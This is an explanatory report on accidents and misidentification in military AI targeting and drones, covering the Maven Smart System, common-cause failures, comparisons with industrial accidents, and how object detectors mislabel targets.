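# Accidents and Misidentification in Military AI and Drones, and How They Differ from Industrial Accidents

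## What counts as an accident in military AI, and what the industrial comparison is

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video and satellite images for targets, to rank the results and, in some weapons, to choose what to hit. Most of this software has learned to recognise patterns from examples, and it makes mistakes. An accident in military AI occurs when the software, its data or the people working with it lead to an attack that no commander intended. Those killed may be soldiers on the attacker's own side or civilians, including passengers on an airliner that a crew mistook for a hostile aircraft.

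An accident differs from an atrocity in that the harm is unintended. A commander who shells a market to kill the people in it has attacked them deliberately, even if the targeting program works flawlessly. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a safety study for a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) observes that human soldiers kill civilians and comrades by mistake and also commit atrocities on purpose. Only the mistakes are accidents, though people can still be to blame for them. An analyst who never checked whether a ten-year-old map was still accurate has made a mistake, for example, and may be to blame for it.

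The US military's official term for an accident of this kind is "unintended engagement". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A commander who bombs an arms depot expecting some deaths next door has not had an accident if the deaths stay within those limits, but very likely has if the planning software predicted two deaths and the strike kills sixty.

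A crew that destroys a school, believing it is a barracks, has hit the building it aimed at. The engagement is unintended only in the sense that the crew meant to hit a barracks. The definition has to include this sense of "unintended", or it would miss some of the worst mistakes. The crew's error is a misidentification, which means taking a person, vehicle, building or aircraft for something it is not.

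Misidentification can cause an unintended engagement, but either can occur without the other. A crane may be mistaken for a missile launcher, but a reviewer may catch the error before anyone fires. A missile with a broken fin may hit a house that was correctly identified as a house. Friendly fire, which military writers also call fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces, whatever the cause.

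The directive's glossary lists several causes of failure, including human error, coding errors, lost communications, poor interaction between operator and machine, jamming, decoys and spoofing (false signals that a system accepts as real). The enemy uses the last three on purpose, but they belong with the accidents because the side that fires still hits something it did not mean to hit. The directive calls for keeping unintended engagements at "acceptable levels" while the force meets its objectives, rather than eliminating them, and it expressly rejects a safety record that comes from never engaging.

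### Three degrees of human control

Scharre sorts automated systems by what a person can do once the machine has started. A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for someone to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can watch and step in. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked after coming home.

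For accidents, the important difference between weapons that need human approval for each attack and weapons that a person only supervises is time. If each attack needs approval, an operator who sees the first one go wrong can withhold the second. A supervisor can only step in after a delay, because signals take time to travel and the operator must realize that something is wrong and then work out what to do. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person can stop it.

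The US directive classifies weapons a little differently. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" weapons therefore count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This category is broader than weapons that wait for permission to fire, because it includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in on their target after launch. The operator can also select a particular formation of enemy tanks as one target, but not a model of tank in general.

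It is unclear how tightly an operator must define a target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the current definitions, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, it is hard to say that a person selected each target.

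Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends on policy as much as engineering. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril as able to run a whole mission unaided, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The same drone would be autonomous in a force that dropped that rule. The capability dates back to at least the early 1990s, when Israel had the Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own. Ukrainian intelligence has also described the V2U, a Russian munition from 2025, as autonomous.

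Unlike these weapons, a decision-support system is software that gathers intelligence and recommends targets or actions, and people then decide. The distinction matters because the directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On its face, the directive therefore excludes a program that only recommends what to bomb, even if commanders follow nearly every recommendation.

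President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move humans from "in" the loop to "on" the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

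### From sensor to strike

There are roughly seven steps between the first picture and the explosion, and a different kind of error can occur at each. Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a farm building.

1. Collect. Drones, satellites, radars, intercepted messages and old records supply the raw material. The error here is bad data: a blurred image, a position thrown off by jamming, a record of what the building was years ago.
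2. Detect. Software marks the places in the image where something of interest seems to be. It may report an object where there is none (a false positive), or it may miss one. A family in the yard that the software misses can matter more than a phantom truck.
3. Classify. The software, or an analyst, attaches a label to the object. If the label reads "rocket launcher" and the truck carries irrigation pipe, this is misidentification in the strict sense.
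4. List. The labelled object becomes an entry with coordinates and a priority. Entries go stale. The truck drives off, or a family moves into the farm building, and the list stays as it was.
5. Review. An analyst checks the entry against the evidence. The characteristic error is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice when one could have seen that it was wrong. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, leads reviewers to throw out advice that was correct.
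6. Approve. A commander weighs the target's value against the expected harm to bystanders and picks a weapon. A sound judgment on a faulty estimate still produces a wrong strike, and so does a hurried judgment on a good one.
7. Fire. The weapon may malfunction, its seeker may lock on to the tractor next to the truck, or the target may have moved during the flight.

Errors get harder to notice at each step of this chain. At the approval step, the commander reads a line of text with a definite label instead of seeing the blurred image, and may have no reason to go back and check the image.

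This makes it hard to sort accidents into human and machine ones. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from a London defence institute, classes the US strike on a school at Minab in Iran as a human error because it appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. That is fair if the test is whether an algorithm malfunctioned. But the commentary also describes it as almost certain that AI tools helped to track or model the target or to match a weapon to it. If fast software passes an old error through to a strike, the whole targeting process has failed, and fixing the algorithm alone would not prevent the next accident.

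### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the American software that connects most of these steps. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and remains the main contractor.

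CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public account of how the system works. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target. People check the labels. A user can select a boxed object, see which nearby aircraft or other weapons could strike it, and compare them by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions in ordinary English and help draft courses of action.

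Of the seven steps, Maven's software does much of the collecting, detecting, classifying and listing, and it puts review, approval and the order to fire on the same screen. It is a decision-support system, so people are supposed to make the final decisions. RUSI calls the degree of human oversight in the 2026 war with Iran unclear.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. At each handover, someone might copy a coordinate wrongly, or might recheck the detection. Putting everything in one program removes both possibilities, and it is hard to know which mattered more.

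The gain in speed is easier to establish. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours. These figures measure staffing and pace, not how many of the targets were the right ones.

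Maven is also spreading. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a summary of the same report, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the additional uses Stanley named.

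### The industrial baseline

Factories are an obvious comparison because American workers have worked beside powerful automatic machines since the early 1960s. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Researchers at Layne's federal institute had earlier reported 61 deaths for the shorter period 1992–2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Layne's stricter reading of the cases may explain the difference. Any such count is approximate because there is no agreed definition of a robot, but both numbers are small. For comparison, 5,283 people died of injuries at work across all US industries in 2023, according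 to Bureau of Labor Statistics data cited on Facilities Management Advisor's *workplace fatalities* page.

Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved a stationary robot, and 24 happened while someone was doing maintenance on the robot, often clearing a jam. In the first American robot death, in 1979, an arm that fetched parts in a car plant struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for another half hour. These machines ran a programmed motion while someone stood in the way, and misidentification played no part. The physical remedy is to keep people out of the cage, and to cut and lock off the power before anyone enters it.

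Deaths also stayed flat, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. If American factories followed the world trend, the risk per robot fell.

Industrial robots injure people more often than they kill them, and the injuries are usually confined to one part of the body. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US safety regulator, recommends that designers focus on preventing finger amputations if they want to limit the harm once a robot makes contact with a person.

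Rare industrial catastrophes belong to a different class. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the surrounding city and killed thousands of people, though estimates of the toll still differ widely. The danger came from a large store of poison close to crowded housing, not from a robot, and most of the people killed were neighbours who had no part in running the plant.

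A military error is plainly deadlier than an everyday factory accident. The strike at Minab killed an estimated 120 children according to NDTV and nearly 200 civilians according to RUSI, about three to five times as many deaths as Layne found for robots in 26 years. This difference shows little about software, because weapons, unlike welding robots, are built to destroy things, and a bomb on the wrong building does the same harm if a clerk with a paper map picked the building. Bhopal killed far more people than any single mistaken strike known to have involved targeting software. Death tolls from single events therefore cannot settle whether military AI is the greater hazard, which depends on how often one fault can repeat, and how far it can spread, before somebody stops it.

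## Why one fault can do more damage than in a factory

A malfunctioning welding robot usually hurts whoever is next to it, and then someone switches it off. A weapon that picks its own targets may be many miles from anyone who could switch it off, and hundreds of other weapons may be running the same software. In his 2016 study, Scharre described what determines how much damage such a weapon could do.

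### Damage potential

Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is and how long a failure lasts before someone corrects it. The hazard depends on the place as well as the machine. A self-driving car, for example, is more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how much distance it can cover. He also wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at the same time, because a software flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

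Scharre gives no equation. The product below is this text's own simplification of his argument:

*total harm = harm per wrong attack × attacks per minute × minutes until halted × units sharing the fault*

Ammunition sets a ceiling, since the units cannot make more attacks than they have munitions.

Suppose a faulty weapon attacks twice a minute and its operators need three minutes to stop it. It will make 6 wrong attacks. If something triggers the same fault in 20 units at once, they will make 120, or 80 if each unit carries only four missiles. These numbers are illustrative and assume a bad case in which every attack is wrong and every unit finds something to shoot at.

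A slow process can do as much harm as a fast one if nobody notices the fault. If planning software recommends striking one wrong building a day and a commander approves every strike, an error that goes unnoticed for 120 days again leads to 120 wrong attacks. Human approval limits the damage only if people find out that the early strikes were mistakes.

Scharre shows the effect of time and reach by comparing two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the aircrew has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours and search a wide area. If the same defect made both weapons mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the Harpy would have much more time and space to find one. Each could still hit only one wrong target, because each destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with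 the same seeker and several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, unless a person had to approve each launch.

People were operating the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre does not claim that a person in the loop prevents the first mistake, but he credits the crews' ability to stop firing with keeping the losses to two. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), casts more doubt on human-machine teams. Greater autonomy can give supervisors more to keep track of while leaving them with a poorer idea of what the machine is doing. Supervisors who cannot tell what has gone wrong will take longer to stop it, or may do the wrong thing.

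### When many units fail together

The last factor in the product, the number of units sharing the fault, matters most when they all fail at once. If a mission uses 100 drones and each has a 1% chance of failing, an average of one drone fails per mission.

Suppose 100 drones fly each mission, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, as they might be with worn bearings, ten or more drones fail together about once in 13 million missions. (The probability is the sum of C(100,k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k) for k from 10 to 100, or about 7.6 in 100 million.) If the whole risk instead comes from one shared fault, such as code that goes wrong in certain weather, all 100 drones fail together in an average of one mission in 100, and none fail in the other 99. Both fleets average one failure per mission, so a commander who looks only at the average cannot tell them apart.

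Engineers call failures from a shared fault common-cause failures. Most real fleets would have both shared and independent faults, but even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that every drone fails at once. If only a tenth of each drone's 1% risk came from a shared fault, all 100 would fail together about once in 1,000 missions.

Shared faults are also harder to find in testing. In the fleet with independent failures, at least one drone fails in 63% of missions, so engineers soon have a failure to examine. The fleet whose only fault is shared has a 60% chance of completing 50 test missions in a row without any failures.

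The best-documented case of this in a drone fleet is a 2023 light show over the harbour at Docklands in Melbourne, where the operator launched 500 drones and lost 427 of them. Australia's transport safety investigator, ATSB (2025), found that the wind passed the drones' published limit shortly after launch and later reached more than twice that limit. The control computer displayed the wind speed but could not sound an alert, and the pilot did not know the display was there. According to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*, the pilot saw drones colliding and ordered the swarm to hold position. While many of the drones were holding, the computer lost contact with almost 400, and most of those came down in the water.

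All the drones met the same wind, so they could fail together without any one of them being faulty, and the pilot's order to stop did not save them. A positioning fault brought down another 89 drones at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, but the operator said they made fail-safe landings and stayed inside the safety boundary, according to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. A shared fault therefore does less harm if all the drones respond by landing. An armed fleet that kept attacking after losing its position would be much more dangerous.

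Buying from several manufacturers may not remove the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research on systems that share a pre-trained component, and some of that work suggests that they tend to fail the same people even when different organisations run them. Two companies' drones could likewise misread the same camouflage if both were built from the same vision model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that when software agents all run on one model, a bad update affects them all, and adding more agents does not dilute the harm.

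*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the worry that one model used everywhere makes the same errors everywhere. But Raghavan has since co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that using one algorithm for all decisions of the same kind is less of a problem than critics suppose. Its examples are civilian, such as hiring and lending, where a common complaint is that the same applicant gets turned down everywhere.

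Part of the defence of shared models also applies to weapons. If the shared model is much better than the alternatives, replacing half the fleet's software for variety would cause more mistakes on average. But the timing of mistakes matters more in war. People have a chance to notice and correct a fault if it causes a hundred wrong strikes over a year, but not if it causes them all in one hour.

Scharre thinks human variety is a safeguard against this kind of failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. This is true of slips and misjudgments, but soldiers also share maps, target lists and training. If they share a wrong list, they can repeat an error almost as consistently as software can, though usually more slowly. Scharre also cites an Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without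 question", a fault that many crews can have at once.

### How AI failures start and why they continue

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI failures into three types and illustrates them with invented but plausible scenarios.

- **Robustness.** The system gets an unusual input and malfunctions. In one scenario, a missile-defence program takes a strange glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors at it.
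- **Specification.** The system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In another scenario, a power company's software earns large profits during a heat wave by running the turbines hard. Its objective takes no account of wear, and dozens of turbines fail. A military equivalent might be a program that scores well for every enemy vehicle it finds and loses nothing for labelling a school bus as one.
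- **Assurance.** People cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Arnold and Toner imagine ambulance dispatchers who notice that their software is sending calls from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers leave it alone because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

Failures of robustness and specification start the wrong attacks, and a failure of assurance lets them continue longer before somebody halts the weapon. The delay grew even though the dispatchers could see the problem on their screens and had the authority to step in.

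Specification failures are especially hard to investigate because no part has to break, so an inquiry that looks only for a broken component may find nothing. The turbine software worked as its programmers had written it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who treats accidents as a failure to control a whole system.

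### Whether accidents are inevitable

Two schools of thought about dangerous technology disagree on how far good management can prevent such failures. The pessimistic one began with the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) was partly a response to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if there is no slack between them, so that trouble in one part passes straight to the next.

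Scharre describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

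Each of these faults was ordinary, and engineers could have prevented any one of them. Perrow argues that they could not have foreseen the combination, and that operators with faulty instruments could not have worked it out in time. On his theory, a fleet of autonomous weapons may run safely for years but will still have a serious accident if armed forces use it for long enough.

Scharre calculates that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on each friendly aircraft it encounters would cause about 100 such accidents in a million encounters. No one can be sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure, either. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it nearer 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably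 closer.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow did not consider every disaster normal in this sense. He judged that some involved serious management failures and were not inevitable results of the technology. An army that fields a drone with a known defect cannot blame the resulting accidents on complexity.

The more optimistic school grew out of studies of organisations that run dangerous technology and have few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, traces it to Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators, who were partly reacting to Perrow. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres are standard examples of these high-reliability organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists a preoccupation with failure,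 a reluctance to simplify and a commitment to resilience among their habits. A drone unit with these habits would investigate a near miss, such as a drone aiming at the wrong truck without firing, as seriously as a case where the drone fired.

Dietterich concludes that, where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. The political scientist Scott Sagan drew up a comparison of the two theories, which UNIDIR reproduces. Applied to weapons, the main disagreements look like this:

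| Issue | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents with a weapon fleet | Good design and management can prevent them | They will happen eventually if the fleet is complex and tightly coupled |
| A backup sensor or an extra human check | Makes the weapon more reliable | Adds interactions that nobody foresaw and encourages crews to take more risks |
| Safety and other aims | Commanders put safety first | Safety competes with surprise, speed and readiness |
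| Near misses | Crews learn from them | Units deny responsibility and report badly, so they learn little |

American submarines provide the strongest military evidence for the optimists. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Forty years later, an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. The only submarine lost in that time, the USS Scorpion in 1968, was not certified.

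Scharre doubts that armed forces could copy this for autonomous weapons in general. Submariners are a small and unusual community, and the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets, with similar technology, have had far more accidents. This contrast fits the argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear forces, that an organisation's ability to judge risks and field reliable systems depends at least as much on bureaucratic factors as on technical ones. Cheap drones used by thousands of ordinary units also differ greatly from a few dozen submarines with specialist crews.

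UNIDIR also notes that a careful crew can respond to surprises on its own ship, but an autonomous weapon may be out of contact when a surprise comes. The crew's good habits can shape how it tests and launches the weapon, but they have no effect after launch until the weapon returns or runs out of ammunition.

The theories are easier to reconcile if reliability changes over time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how an organisation can slowly drift from its safe practices while small incidents remain manageable, until an unlikely event turns the decline into a major accident. On this view, SUBSAFE works as long as the Navy keeps doing the checks. High-reliability habits can make accidents rarer, but no record of safe use justifies assuming that one will never happen. Armed forces therefore also need to limit the harm when an accident happens, for instance by loading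 less ammunition or limiting how many units run new software at once.

### What is particular to weapons

Several of the dangers described so far also exist in civilian industry. Chemical plants can hold large hazards, as Bhopal showed, and industrial plants can fail quickly, as Three Mile Island did. Common-cause failure is also familiar to plant engineers. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the nuclear plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed went over the flood walls and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

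Rivalry can also contribute to accidents outside war. Arnold and Toner list competitive pressure among the conditions that make AI accidents more likely, and their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that did not use machine learning. Boeing rushed it through development and certification to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. Because every 737 MAX shared the same design, the same defect could be present in all of them.

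Military rivalry may create even stronger pressure to field systems quickly than commercial competition does, because a force that falls behind risks losing a war. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded machines that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The Pentagon has faced this pressure in its push for autonomous boats, but it has also shown some restraint. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in a US naval test in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another rammed it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. According to The Independent, the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplies control software for some of the boats.

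Whether a fleet's wrong attacks could kill as many people as an industrial disaster depends on how heavily the fleet is armed. To match a disaster that kills 3,000 people, the 120 wrong attacks in the earlier example would have to kill an average of 25 people each. That is possible with large bombs dropped on occupied buildings, as the toll at Minab shows, but very unlikely with small drones that attack single vehicles. Scharre's scenario of a whole fleet turning on friendly forces was a forecast, made when autonomous weapons, in his words, "generally do not exist". He based it on reasoning about shared software and human reaction times, and had no such disaster as a precedent.

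Other differences are specific to weapons. A weapon is designed to destroy, so it can kill the wrong people even when every mechanical part works perfectly. Engineers also cannot fence it off like a factory robot, because it must be able to reach people or vehicles to be useful.

A weapon also operates in places that its designers do not control and may never have seen. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how a system can lose accuracy when war changes the surroundings it learned from, for example when an army adopts new uniforms. The mix of objects a weapon encounters can also differ from what planners expected. American forces took their Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days included nine ballistic missile attacks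 that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights, nearly all of them friendly.

Testing cannot fully make up for this. By 2016 Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted much more testing. UNIDIR finds it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that use machine learning to choose targets. Even after years of driving a robot tank around a training ground, a force will not have tested it in a war with a real enemy and real civilians.

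The clearest difference is that in war, an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. As Scharre points out, everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. A capable enemy looks for the inputs that cause a weapon to fail and tries to produce them, so a fault that would turn up once in a thousand random missions could turn up every day once the enemy has found it. The enemy may also prolong a failure by jamming the radio link operators would use to halt the weapon. A commander may also order radio silence to keep an attack secret, and then nobody will be watching if the weapon picks the wrong target.

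## How recognition software mistakes one object for another

Recognition software can pick the wrong target even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. When Project Maven's engineers first tried their programs on drone video from Somalia in 2017, some labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a history of Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, lists these errors and adds that the software later improved. An analyst will spot a flying school bus at once, but the same process can also label a farm truck as a rocket launcher, which is much harder to catch.

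### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. A detector is a program that uses these numbers to draw boxes around likely objects, each with a label and a confidence score. Most modern detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable settings.

Engineers train recognition software on examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures and label each one correctly. A training program then adjusts the network's settings until its boxes and labels closely match the human ones. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures.

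After training, the network handles a new picture in four steps. Suppose the picture again shows the farm truck loaded with irrigation pipe.

1. The first layers of calculations pick out edges, corners and patches of colour.
2. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a bundle of tubes behind a cab.
3. At many places in the picture, the network estimates where an object's edges are and scores how well its pattern fits each label on a fixed list.
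4. The network usually produces several overlapping boxes for one truck, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the rest.

The scores still have to become percentages. Suppose the list has only three labels, and the truck scores 4 for "rocket launcher", 2 for "farm truck" and 1 for "background", which means no object of interest. One common method is:

*confidence in a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the labels*

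Here e is about 2.718. The result is roughly 84% for rocket launcher, 11% for farm truck and 4% for background, so the box on the screen reads "rocket launcher, 84%".

With this method the percentages always add up to 100, even if the object is not on the list. If the training pictures included no trucks carrying pipe, training would not have taught the network to tell pipes from launch tubes. The 84% is one label's score relative to the other labels on the list. It is a true probability only if about 84% of objects with that score match their labels. Engineers call a detector with this property "calibrated" and have to check for it using pictures whose contents they already know.

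Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early Maven programs examined each video frame separately. The software might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the object's label flickered on and off. The analysts in Somalia found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Maven's team also had to decide how to mark a person on the screen. A solid blob could hide an object on the person's shoulder, possibly a weapon, while a box left it visible.

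A false label is likely to repeat from one frame to the next, because a rock that looks like a building in one frame looks much the same a fraction of a second later. Requiring the same label in several consecutive frames therefore removes fewer mistakes than it would if errors were random. If 5% of frames produced a false label at random, three in a row would occur only once in 8,000 tries.

### Where to set the threshold

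A detector gives a score to nearly everything in the picture, and the display draws boxes only around objects that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false positives, but it also hides real targets with low scores, such as a tank half covered by a tree. Lowering it restores those targets but adds false positives. No threshold avoids both errors unless every real target scores higher than every other object.

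Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles on a road, and 20 of them are military. At a medium threshold, it finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 5% of the civilian ones as military. That makes 18 true alarms (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only 27% of the 67 alarms are right.

The table shows how the result might change at other thresholds. All the figures are invented.

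| Threshold | Military vehicles found, of 20 | Civilian vehicles reported, of 980 | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 196 | 9% | 80% |
| Middle | 18 | 49 | 27% | 95% |
| High | 12 | 5 | 71% | 99% |
| So high that nothing passes | 0 | 0 | No alarms | 98% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 vehicles that the software classified correctly. At the middle threshold it is 95%, mostly because the software correctly ignored 931 civilian vehicles. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. A useless program that never reports anything would score 98%.

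The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of true targets among everything the system examines:

*share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of real targets that the software finds, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports. On the road, b is 2%. If the same software examines an armoured column in which 800 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it raises 720 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are right. A test on a range crowded with tanks can therefore make a detector look much safer than it would be on a busy road.

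Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the software's output is used for. An analyst with time to look has to check only 67 vehicles instead of 1,000, but will miss two targets. A drone that attacked every vehicle above the threshold would attack 49 civilian ones.

Maven produced many false positives for years. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy*, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. Kraus writes that on their busiest day, American officers used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians. At ten per square kilometre, Maven would make that many false detections in an area less than half the size of Manhattan, and people would have to find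 and discard them.

The best threshold also depends on what the software is looking for. Mistaking a harmless object for a weapon can get civilians killed, so a cautious commander would want a high threshold for weapons. The same commander would want a low threshold for bystanders, because the greater danger is missing one.

Software can be very good at finding bystanders. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's team tested its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid early in the project, the software also spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Most of its detections at the time were wrong, but a detector can raise many false alarms and still miss few people. The shepherd is a single case in which the analyst is known to have been slow, so it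 does not show how often the software would beat an analyst.

### When the surroundings change

A detector's error rates apply only to conditions like those in which engineers measured them. Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the network may use the sand's colour to identify tanks. A tank in snow may get a confidence score too low to appear on the screen, while a water tanker on a sandy farm may score higher than it should.

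*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, because the background had changed from dry, yellowish earth to dense jungle. If those percentages are the share of real targets found, the software would find 14 of the 20 military vehicles in the earlier example in Afghanistan and six in the Philippines. If false positives stayed at 49, the share of correct alarms would fall from 22% to 11%, though the number of false positives would probably change too.

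After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans responded by gathering more satellite pictures and pressing their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Maven's engineers also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

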